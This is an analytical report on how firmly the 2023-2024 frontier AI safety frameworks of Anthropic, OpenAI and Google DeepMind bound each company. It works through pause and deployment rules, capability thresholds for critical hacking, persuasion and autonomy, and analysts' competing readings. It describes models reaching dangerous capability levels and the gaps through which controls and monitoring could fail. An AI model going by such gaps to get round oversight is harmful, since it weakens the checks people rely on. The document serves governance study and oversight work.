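|---|---|---|
| 1 | A monthly report proposes raising the pre-mitigation score for persuasion to "high" and gives the test evidence. | The Preparedness team |
| 2 | The evidence is good enough, so OpenAI must hold back the unprotected model and secure it against thieves, probably including foreign disinformation groups. | The chair of the Safety Advisory Group |
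| 3 | The Preparedness team proposes mitigations to bring the model back to "medium". | The Safety Advisory Group, which agrees |
| 4 | The new score and the plan go to the top of the company for a final decision. | OpenAI's leadership, which agrees; the board does not overrule it |
| 5 | Repeated tests put the model at "high" before mitigation and "medium" after it. | The Preparedness team |
| 6 | An audit confirms the result, and OpenAI clears the model for release. | Outside auditors, if OpenAI can find "qualified and effective" ones |

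The rule took effect at step 2, when the chair accepted the evidence. OpenAI's staff therefore had to argue for the restriction before it applied, whereas under Anthropic's policy the test result itself triggered a pause and staff then had to argue for lifting it. If OpenAI's chair found the evidence weak, or the leadership disagreed at step 4, the model would keep its lower score and the rule would not apply.

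OpenAI didn't show what such a disagreement would look like, because everyone in the scenario agrees. It also didn't specify the mitigations. Mitigation is the hard part with a persuasive model, because the same skill can serve a health campaign or a fraud.

### Scenario 2: a forecast of critical hacking ability

In the other case, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting models. Using it, the team projects that a model now in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, when training finishes, and asks for a fast-track decision. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast.

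OpenAI must then "not continue with the training and development of that model" until mitigations ensure a post-mitigation score of "high" or below. It must also protect the model from any new kinds of thief it might now attract. This amounts to a pause, triggered by a forecast months before the danger exists. The scenario is therefore evidence that the development rule could require OpenAI to stop training. Anthropic's first policy has no close equivalent, because Anthropic explicitly declined to treat its forecasts as hard commitments.

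Ending the pause again depends on judgement. The advisory group chooses mitigations, the chief executive approves them and the board does not object. In monthly tests, the Preparedness team finds that the mitigations are enough to keep the model at "high". An outside audit, again if OpenAI can find suitable auditors, has to confirm this before further training makes the model "critical". Because OpenAI paused early, the model being tested is not yet critically dangerous, so the team can only infer that safeguards which work now will still work when the model is much better at hacking. If the inference is wrong, OpenAI will have followed its procedure and will still have a model with critical abilities and inadequate safeguards.

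### Would the rules ever apply?

Several critics thought OpenAI had set its levels so high that the rules might not constrain it until far too late. A "critical" hacking model, for example, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels, across all software projects" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a goal. A "critical" persuader can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. Mowshowitz called the three alternative definitions of "critical" autonomy "five-alarm fires" and wanted OpenAI to stop well before any of them. SaferAI also objected to the level below "critical", finding it unacceptable that OpenAI could rely on the security it then had while training a model able to help an undergraduate make a bioweapon. Some readers worried that a model could cause a catastrophe without meeting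 any of the definitions of "critical".

One defence of the levels is that "high" corresponds roughly to what very skilled people can already do. This is less reassuring once a model can do the same work cheaply for millions of users at once.

A rule with a high threshold can be clear and firm in its wording but require nothing for years. Something like that seems to have happened with the deployment rule. OpenAI had already replaced the Beta by July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which rated "high" according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

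OpenAI could also change the levels themselves. It called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to update them frequently. That was honest, and no worse than Anthropic's use of placeholder tests, but it let the company loosen both rules without changing their wording. If OpenAI raised the threshold for "high", it could release models that the deployment rule had previously blocked.

The rules were in force despite the "Beta" label, though much of the testing behind them was still only outlined. Software companies use "Beta" for a product that people can already use but that will change. OpenAI announced that it was adopting this initial version, and in its *OpenAI safety update*, OpenAI (2024) referred to the framework as one "we developed and adopted last year".

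Because the framework left so much open, Mowshowitz concluded that it "relies upon honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". He could mostly accept the deployment rule if "medium" meant robustly medium, but not if it meant that the company had adjusted the model until it scored 2.9 on a scale where 3 is "high". He was still pleased that the framework existed and said it had exceeded his expectations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his 2025 post on its replacement, he stood by "essentially everything" he had written.

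### How OpenAI restated the rules

OpenAI's later summaries are worded more firmly, though not always accurately. In the May 2024 update, OpenAI made a promise without the word "aiming": "We won't release a new model if it crosses a 'Medium' risk threshold" until safeguards bring the post-mitigation score "back to 'Medium'". This misstates the rule, because a model that crosses the threshold for "medium" scores "medium", which the framework allowed. Since safeguards were meant to bring the score "back to 'Medium'", OpenAI presumably meant a model that rises above "medium".

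In February 2025, fourteen months after first publishing the two rules, OpenAI repeated them accurately in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the AI summit in Paris. It presented them as rules it was still following, introducing them with the word "Currently", but announced a revised framework for later that year. In April, OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* replaced the post-mitigation scores with a requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized".

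In its report on that change, Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". Many people remembered the rule this way, and they were right if "risk" means the risk that OpenAI judged to remain after its safeguards. The Beta did not forbid OpenAI to release a model whose underlying abilities were "high" or even "critical".

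## Did Google DeepMind's 2024 text commit it to anything beyond making a plan?

The clearest promise in Google DeepMind's framework is that once a model passes a set of early warning evaluations, "we will formulate a response plan". The company went further in saying it would apply safeguards to such a model and in describing a halt to work if the safeguards were not ready. But both statements depend on what is "appropriate", and in May 2024 Google DeepMind had not said what was appropriate for any of its capability levels. The framework does not use the word "commit", and it has no pledge to pause like Anthropic's or ban on deploying certain models like OpenAI's.

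### What each sentence left the company free to do

These are the main statements in Google DeepMind's text, from the weakest to the strongest:

| What Google DeepMind wrote | What it remained free to do |
|---|---|
| The framework is "exploratory", and the company is "piloting" it | Change any part of it |
| "We aim to have this initial framework implemented by early 2025" | Implement it later |
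| It is "aiming to evaluate" its models at each sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Test less often |
| It "will define" early warning evaluations with a specific pass condition | Choose the tests and the pass mark |
| It "will formulate a response plan" when a model passes them | Decide what the plan contains |
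| It will "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds" | Decide which mitigations are appropriate |

Google DeepMind could miss any of its aims without breaking its word. That matters most for the testing interval, because timely warning depends on it. The company said it would design its evaluations to give warning when a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of a CCL. It aimed to test at the same sixfold interval. A model that falls just short of triggering the warning at one unit of effective compute may therefore reach the CCL just after six units, when the next test is due. Even if staff run that test on time, the warning may come just before the model reaches the CCL, and if they run it late, the model may already be past it. Anthropic also planned a sixfold buffer, but it promised to test after every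 fourfold increase, which left some room between the warning and the threshold. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that Google DeepMind's interval was "only an aim, not a commitment".

Outsiders could not have recognised the trigger either, because the company had not yet set the pass conditions. On the day of the launch, Albergotti (2024) wrote in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the document gave little technical detail about how the evaluations would work.

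The sentence about a response plan uses a firm verb, but a plan is easy to produce. On its own, the sentence would allow Google DeepMind to write a plan that changed little.

The promise to "apply appropriate mitigations" partly closes that gap by committing the company to something beyond planning. Because a CCL marks heightened risk "without additional mitigation", the company's ordinary safeguards presumably would not count as appropriate. The company would break its promise if a model passed the evaluations and it wrote a plan but released the model with no extra protection.

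Above that minimum, the company could choose what to do. In the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Dragan, King and Dafoe wrote that the mitigation plan should consider "the overall balance of benefits and risks". They warned that stronger mitigations might slow innovation and make the technology less widely available. The company could therefore judge a safeguard inappropriate either because the danger did not call for it or because it would slow innovation or limit access too much. Most policymakers weigh such trade-offs, but a promise that allows this much discretion is very hard to break.

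### Hold, or write a better test?

Google DeepMind recognised that a model might reach the threshold in an early warning evaluation before the safeguards were ready. In that case, it wrote, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", for instance a more precise early warning evaluation. These steps were meant to ensure that no model would reach a critical capability level (CCL) without "appropriate security mitigations", and that the company would not deploy a model that had reached one without "appropriate deployment mitigations".

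On the weaker reading, the second "or" lets Google DeepMind choose freely between the two responses it listed. If a model reached an early warning threshold while the security work was months behind, the company could meet its commitment by commissioning a new test and continue training in the meantime.

On the stronger reading, the purpose limits the choice. A driver might say, "I'll stop, or check the fuel gauge more often, to make sure we don't run out before the next petrol station." Checking more often is reasonable for a while, but once the tank is nearly empty, the driver has to stop. Likewise, if a more precise test shows that a model is still well short of the CCL, training can safely continue. If it shows that the model is about to reach the CCL and the security is still not ready, another test will not help, and the company has to stop.

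The stronger reading fits the sentence better, because the statement of purpose would add nothing on the weaker one. It still falls short of a firm promise. The sentence uses "would", while the response-plan sentence uses "will". The hypothetical case may explain "would", but a model passing its evaluations was equally hypothetical in 2024, and the company wrote "will" there. The phrase "to ensure" also describes the company's aim. If a new test gave false reassurance and the model reached the CCL unprotected, Google DeepMind could fairly say that it had done what it described.

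Mowshowitz summarised the passage as a promise to halt development and deployment until the mitigations are in place, but that omits the alternative the passage allows. METR likewise treated the framework as sharing its key elements with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Anthropic also allowed itself to replace a test that was too sensitive, but it had to stop training first and publish its revised policy before resuming. Google DeepMind could keep training while its staff wrote the new test, and it did not promise to tell anyone that the original test had been triggered.

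### No capability had a safeguard attached to it

Even on the stronger reading, the framework does not specify which mitigations are "appropriate". Google DeepMind listed seven CCLs, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It also listed five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice (level 0) to specialised hardware that generally prevents people from accessing the weights at all (level 4), and four levels of deployment mitigation, but it did not say which levels applied to which CCL.

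The CCL for helping amateurs with biological weapons is called "Bio amateur enablement level 1", but the text does not link it to Security Level 1 or to the first level of deployment mitigations. The shared numbering makes this easy to miss. The "1" in the CCL's name only means that the company might add a higher level later.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that its mitigation plans were unfinished. It called the deployment measures "illustrative" and said they would need tailoring to different uses and risks. Under "Future work", it wrote that it would develop plans "that map the CCLs to the security and deployment levels described" as it came to understand the risks better. Mowshowitz described the result as "a box labeled 'mitigation plan here'".

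Some of the strictest wording in the document had no force because Google DeepMind had not said which capabilities would put a model at which deployment level. At the second level, the company sets a target for how well the safeguards must hold up, and deployment takes place "only after" it has shown that they meet the target. That is as firm as the "only" in OpenAI's deployment rule, but it would apply only if Google DeepMind assigned a model to that level. At the third level, the company would need high confidence that nobody could access the dangerous capability, and it described the technical means of ensuring this as an open research problem. If it had assigned any CCL to that level, it would have been promising to withhold a model that reached that CCL until researchers solved the problem. Without the assignment, nobody could tell whether the company would ever have to withhold a model.

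The missing plans are also in tension with the framework's own principles. Its first page says the core components of responsible capability scaling include preparing mitigation plans "in advance" for when models attain dangerous capability levels. The response plan technically qualifies, because the warning should come before a model reaches the CCL. But the company would write the plan only after the warning, under the pressure that an if-then commitment is meant to avoid.

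In an interview with Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Rob Wiblin called the framework "kind of a promise" to write a full set of if-then commitments the following year. This slightly overstates the commitment, because the early 2025 date applies to the aim of implementing the framework, and the sentence about mapping has no date. Anthropic had also put off writing its rules for ASL-4, but it could not train models past the ASL-3 threshold until it had written them. Google DeepMind set itself no such deadline, although it added recommended security levels in version 2 and tied most CCLs to "risk acceptance criteria" in version 3.

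### An example: the alarm for amateur bioweapons

Suppose that in 2025 Google DeepMind is partway through training a new version of Gemini, its main family of models. The model passes the early warning evaluations for Bio amateur enablement level 1, which means that it may soon be able to give a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological threat. The weights have only ordinary industry protection. The framework has this to say about what happens next:

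- **The response plan.** The company must write one, based on its analysis of the CCL and the test results, and must consider any other risks it has found and how people will use the model. It gave itself no deadline. It did not say who writes or approves the plan, or whether training continues in the meantime.
- **The mitigations.** The company must apply appropriate ones. These might be filters that block dangerous questions about pathogens, or safeguards that a red team has to test before release. Better security might mean restricting access to the weights a little or a great deal.
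- **The halt.** If those mitigations are not ready, the company would put work on hold or use additional protocols, so that the model does not reach the CCL with inadequate security. It did not say who judges whether a new test is precise enough to rely on.
- **Disclosure.** The company need not tell anyone. It was "exploring internal policies" about when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies", which it did not name.

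A cautious manager could have followed the framework by stopping training immediately, tightly securing the weights, and refusing to release the model until a red team had failed to get anything useful out of it. A bolder manager could also have followed it by ordering a more precise test, learning that the model was still some way from the critical capability level, finishing training with slightly better security, and releasing the model behind a new filter.

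Google DeepMind would have violated the text if it had let training run past the critical capability level (CCL) without doing anything to protect the weights, or had released the finished model with no added safeguard. An employee could have pointed to the sentence the company ignored. Outsiders probably could not have, because Google DeepMind did not promise to publish its test results.

Anthropic and OpenAI had left themselves less discretion than Google DeepMind over a similar model. Mowshowitz thought this CCL was very close to OpenAI's "critical" level for weapons. If so, OpenAI's rules would have barred it from releasing the model or developing it further until safeguards lowered the score.

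### How Google DeepMind explained the text

Readers soon asked what "deployment" meant, and a senior staff member answered online that it meant external deployment unless the company said otherwise, because most AI researchers use the word that way. The halt sentence therefore did not prevent Google's own staff from using a model without deployment mitigations after it had reached a CCL, though the security condition still applied. OpenAI's definition left a similar gap. The gap is odd in Google DeepMind's framework because two of its CCLs cover speeding up or automating AI research, which a company could do without releasing anything. The staff member accepted that those CCLs would require thought about internal use, and pointed out that the second deployment level already includes some monitoring of it.

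Other readers noticed that the framework seemed not to require any testing after release, when users may find better ways of prompting a model. The same staff member said this was poor wording and that the company had meant the three-month interval to cover released models too. On this reading, the schedule covered more models, but it was still only an aim. Both explanations appeared outside the framework, so someone who read only the official document would not have known about them.

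The company used tentative language mainly because it did not yet know enough. Dragan and colleagues called the underlying research "nascent" and said the risks were beyond the capabilities of models at the time. They expected to learn from implementing the framework and planned to keep working during the pilot on which mitigations suited which CCL.

Three of the people behind the framework later accepted the main criticism of it, that it contained no commitments. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote that commentators had "(accurately)" pointed this out, and attributed it to the early state of the science and the need for best practice to evolve. They added that the framework had to cover many uses of frontier models across Google, whereas a smaller company might have a single chatbot and a service for developers, and that this affected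 the mitigation plans, among other things. Mapping CCLs to mitigations was a high priority for them.

They also argued that what mattered was "whether the work is actually done", and said that the company had tested Gemini 1.5 thoroughly enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. That is good evidence that Google DeepMind took its testing aims seriously, but little evidence about the halt, because a model that far from danger would not have set off the alarm.

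Shah went further in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025. Speaking personally and not for Google, Shah said the first framework gave the public a more accurate picture of what the company would do than stronger wording would have. Shah said that Google was "very paranoid about commitments" and that this made its words easier to trust than those of its rivals. Critics such as Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard AI Lab Watch, had found the document weak and unambitious. Shah doesn't really contradict them, having defended the text for not promising much. But if Google chose its words that carefully, readers have some reason to take each "will" in the framework literally, and to assume that the "would" and the "or" in the halt sentence were deliberate too.

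### A firmer promise within the week

Google DeepMind published the framework on the Friday before the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. Some readers suspected that the company had hurried to have something to show there. To some extent, the company did present the framework as something for the summit. On the eve of the meeting, *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024) offered it as a contribution to the discussions about shared approaches to managing risk.

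At the summit, Google DeepMind joined fifteen other companies in a pledge with much stronger wording. They agreed to say which risks they deemed intolerable. According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), they also committed, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below their thresholds. Google DeepMind had not included this commitment in its framework a few days earlier. The pledge also offers no alternative to stopping, such as writing a better test, though it lets the companies set the thresholds themselves.

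## How did analysts decide which texts were commitments?

Analysts disagreed about which of the three frameworks contained commitments, mostly because they used different tests. Some looked at the verbs a company used, some at the topics it covered, and some at whether an outsider could tell if it had failed to do what it said. The choice of test mattered most for Google DeepMind. Zach Stein-Perlman found no commitments in its framework in May 2024, but that August METR counted the same document among three examples of "detailed public commitments".

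### Verbs and advance rules

Stein-Perlman published *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024) in the few days between the framework's launch and the Seoul summit. Stein-Perlman based the verdict that the framework "doesn't contain commitments" on two separate complaints.

One complaint is that Google DeepMind often used "aim" and never used "commit". Stein-Perlman pointed out, for example, that its testing schedule was an aim and not a commitment.

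The other complaint is that Google DeepMind had not tied any safeguard to a test result or other trigger. Stein-Perlman thought this left the framework "not precise enough to be possible to commit to". The company could have promised to run its tests on schedule, but without such triggers, changing "aim" to "commit" would not have committed it to the right safeguards for each result.

The complaint about missing rules is the stronger one, because counting words is an unreliable way to find promises. OpenAI used "commit" only once in setting out its rules on deployment and development, yet those rules are among the strictest in the three frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote that it "will formulate a response plan", which Stein-Perlman quoted but didn't count as a commitment. Strictly speaking it is one, but it requires so little that the omission hardly matters. Stein-Perlman's narrower claim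 elsewhere in the review, that there were no advance commitments "about safety practices", is easier to defend, though Google DeepMind's promise to apply "appropriate" mitigations is a weak exception.

Stein-Perlman did not object to companies describing plans they were not ready to promise, and found Google DeepMind's details about testing reasonable. But Stein-Perlman thought a company should ideally make hard commitments, also say what it expects to do, and make clear which is which. Otherwise a reader may rely on a plan that the company feels free to drop. Anthropic had made this distinction at least once, when it labelled its capability forecasts "not hard commitments".

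In the same review, Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's policy promising so far, but thought it lacked the most important part, the tests and safety practices for ASL-4. Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's framework "unpromising", arguing that its thresholds were far too high, that it did not cover internal use, and that OpenAI might have to share models with Microsoft regardless. OpenAI had also released its model GPT-4o without publishing the risk scorecard.

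The last of these complaints about OpenAI is about the company's conduct, and none is about its choice of verbs. Stein-Perlman didn't justify either brief verdict in detail and acknowledged that others disagreed. "Unpromising" therefore doesn't rule out that OpenAI's rules were commitments, because a company can firmly commit to a rule that critics think applies much too late.

### Matching passages to shared topics

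METR's comparison, published on 29 August 2024, started from the pledge that sixteen companies had made at Seoul. METR looked for passages in the three existing frameworks that covered the same matters and arranged them under eight headings, with long quotations from each company.

Under one heading, "Conditions for Halting Development and Deployment", METR described commitments to stop deploying models and, if necessary, to stop developing them. It quoted Anthropic's promise to pause, OpenAI's development rule, and Google DeepMind's sentence about putting work on hold "or" using additional protocols, but it did not comment on the "or".

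This method shows which topics the companies had in common, but it is less good at showing how firmly each company had bound itself. METR did describe the force of the passages, but it used one description per topic for all three companies. Each description fits some of the quotations beneath it badly:

| Topic | METR's description | A passage that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | "Commitments" | Google DeepMind "would" halt, or do something else |
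| When to test | "Requirements" | Google DeepMind was "aiming to evaluate" its models on a schedule |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities | "Intentions" | Anthropic wrote "we commit to perform mid-training fine-tuning and evaluations" |
| Accountability | "Exploratory intentions" | OpenAI wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its scorecard evaluations |

The shared descriptions make Google DeepMind's text on halting and the timing of tests look firmer than it was, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's text on the other two topics look weaker. METR's summary also overstates Google DeepMind's position. It says that developers "commit to securing model weights" as capabilities grow, but Google DeepMind had only listed security measures that "may be applied".

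### How one sentence became both an aim and a requirement

Analysts disagreed most clearly about Google DeepMind's testing schedule. Stein-Perlman read "We are aiming to evaluate our models" as an aim. METR quoted the same sentence but wrote that all three frameworks "require" evaluations, both at regular intervals and when effective compute has grown significantly. METR wanted to know how often each company planned to test, while Stein-Perlman wanted to know whether Google DeepMind would break its word if it tested less often. Stein-Perlman was right about how binding the sentence was, because testing less often would not break a stated aim.

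The halt sentence is harder to classify. METR included it because it describes stopping. Stein-Perlman did not discuss it, and presumably did not think it changed the verdict. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, a 2024 comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains both reactions. It first states that all three companies specify conditions under which they would pause training or deployment. It later states that Google DeepMind "does not specify conditions for halting development", beyond saying that it would halt if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the mitigations were ready.

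Both statements are defensible because they answer different questions. Google DeepMind did describe a situation in which it might stop, but it had not said which mitigations had to be ready, so nobody could tell whether that situation had arisen. "Commitments to stop" is too strong because the company left itself an alternative. But the sentence also describes an outcome the company meant to prevent, so "no commitments" is a little too harsh.

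METR has ties to the companies whose policies it lists. As ARC Evals, it helped Anthropic write its policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. It has also worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on pilot risk assessments, and the companies have given it access to their models. It offers support to laboratories considering a framework. This work gives METR some reason to see the first frameworks as real examples of the idea it had promoted. But METR has a policy on conflicts of interest, and it warns in *Published company policies* that listing a policy does not mean endorsing its substance. It also printed the disputed passages in full, so readers can check its descriptions against them.

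In a later edition, which covers twelve companies, METR introduced the frameworks as "protocols", a more neutral word.

### Firm promises with vague terms

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, examined only Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks in its response to the US standards body NIST. It called several of their pledges "costly signals" that the companies meant what they said. These included Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's promises to test specially trained worst-case versions of its models and to act when any one category of risk rose.

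A costly signal is one that others can believe because sending it insincerely would hurt the sender. These pledges fit that description only partly. A company loses little when it publishes a promise to pause, and the large losses would come later, if a model triggered the pause. But critics can hold the promise against the company as soon as it is published.

The federation also described how a company could avoid the larger cost. Anthropic's threshold for misuse was a "substantial" increase in risk, and OpenAI's threshold for "high" risk from weapons included "meaningfully improved assistance". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had reached either threshold. Because safeguards are expensive, a company would have a motive to choose the reading that let it carry on, even if that followed only the text of its framework and not the spirit.

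This complaint differs from Stein-Perlman's about verbs. The federation accepted that Anthropic and OpenAI had made commitments and had specified mitigations in advance. It worried that even a firmly worded promise does little if nobody can agree on when it applies. The federation wanted companies to put numbers on their thresholds where they could, and concluded that a "meaningfully binding" framework would first need better ways of measuring risk. It also warned that too much precision could lead staff to tick outdated boxes instead of using their judgement.

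OpenAI wrote "We will be running these evaluations continually", including whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its feedback, SaferAI described this as something OpenAI "aims" to do, and thought the schedule wiser than Anthropic's if OpenAI was "able to stick to it". METR treated the same kind of statement as a requirement. SaferAI may have been more sceptical of the word "will", or it may simply have been paraphrasing loosely.

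The Effective Altruism Forum comparison used two more tests. One was how each company described its own document. The author singled out Anthropic for defining its policy as a "public commitment". That quotation comes from the second version of the policy, published in October 2024, so it is not direct evidence about the 2023 text. Anthropic had, however, used the same words when it announced the original. Labels are weak evidence in any case, because a document called a commitment can consist mostly of aims, and OpenAI included a strict prohibition in what it called a living document.

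The other standard was whether the companies had written concrete "ifs" and "thens". Under this standard, a real plan would name the test, the date, the score that triggers a safeguard and the safeguard itself, with evidence that the test and the safeguard work. None of the three companies came close to meeting it, and the author described part of Anthropic's second version as a "plan to make a plan". The standard is much stricter than METR's, and all three companies fare worse under it. It is also stricter than a promise needs to be. OpenAI's ban on deploying a model rated "high" after mitigation specifies the consequence, even though OpenAI had not settled the tests that would produce the rating.

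### Grading a framework against criteria

In September 2024 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a more systematic approach. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set out seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them. A grader would give each criterion a mark from A to F. Three parts of the rubric bear on whether a framework binds its author:

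- **Clarity** is one of the indicators for the criterion of transparency. The company should describe its commitments precisely, without jargon, and use its terms consistently. Otherwise two people can read the same text and disagree about what the company has promised.
- **Feasibility** is about how hard the commitments are to meet. Graders ask whether the necessary science exists, and whether the company has the skills and money.
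- **Compliance** is about how likely the company is to keep its commitments. Graders look for someone responsible for implementing the framework, incentives for staff to follow it, monitoring, and people to oversee the process.

A framework can score high on one of these criteria and low on another. A company that promises only to write a plan should do well on feasibility, since writing a plan is easy, but badly on clarity if nobody knows what the plan must contain. Anthropic's higher safety levels would have the opposite problem, because it warned that complying with them "may sometimes require research or technical breakthroughs", which makes the promise demanding and its feasibility doubtful. Alaga and colleagues had a good reason to include feasibility, because a developer may rely on a safeguard in its framework and discover too late that it cannot build it. But feasibility does not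 measure how much a company has promised, so the vaguest framework could easily get the best mark for it.

Compliance belongs mainly to the organisational sense of "binding". Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, but a reader could not tell from it whether the company rewarded employees for raising problems. The researchers suggested three ways of grading: a survey of independent experts, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, compare their reasons and may then change their marks), or an audit. Only auditors would see confidential information and have access to key staff, and graders would need both to judge compliance confidently.

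The rubric has no separate test for whether a sentence is a commitment. The researchers wrote throughout about "the commitments" in a framework, as if graders would already have identified them. They also wrote, in their general description of the frameworks, that developers specify safeguards for each level of risk and commit to using them when a test shows that a model has reached that level, which is more than Google DeepMind had provided.

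The paper includes a table of grades for five hypothetical frameworks, so the table is not evidence that Alaga and colleagues rated any of the three companies' texts.

### Discretion in later frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that nobody had put the GovAI rubric into practice by December 2025. The SaferAI researchers asked what the frameworks of twelve companies "actually commit each company to do". They used 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and an explanation.

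Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on far more than the force of their wording, but they did find that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. It was often unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues accepted that this flexibility might be pragmatic while the science was uncertain, but it made it hard for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. They concluded that the frameworks worked better for a company's own planning than for holding it to account.

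The analysts studied later versions of the frameworks, so their finding does not cover the three original texts. But the problem already existed in 2024, when Google DeepMind promised "appropriate" mitigations without saying what they were.

### What a text demands, requests or allows

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenAI's April 2025 framework with a method from the study of everyday objects. The method examines an object's affordances, which are the things it makes possible or easy for a particular user. They classified the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. In these terms, a road sign requests that drivers slow down, while a locked gate refuses them entry. Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody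 can work around them.

The analysts applied these terms to three decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership, its internal Safety Advisory Group, and its board's safety committee. For each, they took sentences from the framework and recorded what those sentences allowed it to do. They also compared the risks OpenAI had chosen to evaluate with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled by MIT researchers.

Coggins and colleagues found that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of those risks and demands evaluation of none. It encourages deploying models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. The safety group can recommend safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation or decide without the group. The board may reverse the decision. The researchers classified this as a request that the board intervene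 when required, not a demand. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any mitigation.

The analysis is most useful where it identifies who can set a rule aside. An analyst who looks only at verbs could find a firm "will" in one paragraph and miss a sentence elsewhere that lets an executive overrule that commitment.

The researchers' headline finding of no demands rests partly on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which cannot force anyone to do anything. By that standard, no voluntary policy could contain a demand, however strictly worded, and even Anthropic's promise to pause would be a request. The test mixes the wording of a promise with the power to enforce it, so it cannot separate a firmly worded framework from a vague one.

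The researchers also applied the standard unevenly. They found that the framework "refuses" to let the safety group block a decision by OpenAI's leadership. If they could read the framework as refusing something, they could presumably also read it as demanding something. Their word "encourages" is debatable too. They based it on OpenAI's decision to stop using the "low" and "medium" ratings, which many readers would say only allows the company to release models at those levels.

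The study covers one version of one company's framework. Its finding about the chief executive does not show that OpenAI's 2023 ban on deploying "high" models was weakly worded.

### Coding every commitment

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, came closest to a systematic reading of the original texts. The study mainly examined whether companies tell readers about changes to their frameworks, so Zhu first had to define a commitment. The definition is very broad and covers any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice "at any strength from *must* to *may*".

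The study ranks commitments by their wording:

1. "Must", "will", "commit to", and plain descriptions of what the company does
2. "Intend", "aim" and "expect"
3. "May", "could" and "consider"
4. "Recommend" and "encourage"

On this scale, Google DeepMind's aim to test its models regularly is a commitment, but a weaker one than Anthropic's promise to do so. Stein-Perlman would not call it a commitment. Both approaches treat "aim" as weaker than "will" and differ only in where they put the cut-off. Readers of a count of "commitments" therefore need to know what the analyst counted as one.

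Zhu counted 73 commitments in Anthropic's first policy, 41 in OpenAI's Beta and 33 in Google DeepMind's second version. Zhu did not code Google DeepMind's first version, so the three companies' first frameworks cannot all be compared on this measure. The totals also do not show which company promised most, because they include statements that a company "may" do something, and because an analyst who splits one long sentence into three gets a higher number.

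A scale of verbs also can't show how much a company promised to do. "We will formulate a response plan" and "we will not continue with deployment" would both be in the top group, but they place very different limits on a company. Zhu partly dealt with this by also coding who must act, what triggers the action, what follows from a test result, and how much the company must disclose. Zhu rejected coding only verbs because most of the important changes between versions were in these other features, which is good evidence against judging a framework by its verbs alone.

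Zhu counted a sentence as a commitment only if the company was its grammatical subject. Taken literally, that would exclude the short form of OpenAI's deployment rule, which begins "Only models" and is one of the firmest sentences in any of the frameworks. The longer version would qualify because its subject is "we."

Zhu coded the sentences with help from Claude, checked many of the results individually, and had Claude models repeat the work. The repeat runs agreed closely on whether a change to a commitment was important. But no other person coded the sentences independently, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote one of the policies under study. Zhu has released the quotations and codes so others can check them.

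### The verdicts side by side

The table omits the GovAI rubric because the paper that introduced it did not apply it to any real framework. It also omits the study by Stelling and colleagues because that study's finding on discretion is about later frameworks in general.

| Analyst | Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman | Verbs and advance rules, applied in detail only to Google DeepMind | Promising, but lacks tests and safety practices for ASL-4 | Unpromising, partly because its thresholds are too high | Contains no commitments |
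| METR | Matching passages to shared topics | Detailed public commitments | Detailed public commitments | Detailed public commitments |
| Federation of American Scientists | Costliness of the pledges and precision of the terms | Serious commitments with loose thresholds | Serious commitments with loose thresholds | Not covered |
| Effective Altruism Forum comparison | Self-description and concrete "ifs" and "thens" | Defined as a commitment, but short of concrete rules (second version) | Short of concrete rules | Short of concrete rules, with little detail on halting |
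| Coggins and colleagues | What the text demands, requests or allows | Not covered | Guarantees no mitigation (April 2025 version) | Not covered |
| Zhu | Coding each commitment by strength and content | 73 commitments of varying strength | 41 commitments of varying strength | First version not coded |

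## Who could hold a company to its framework, and who could change it?

In 2023 and 2024, nobody outside the three companies could order them to follow their frameworks, and each company could rewrite its own. The frameworks differed mainly in how hard they were to change and whether the public would learn of a change in time to object.

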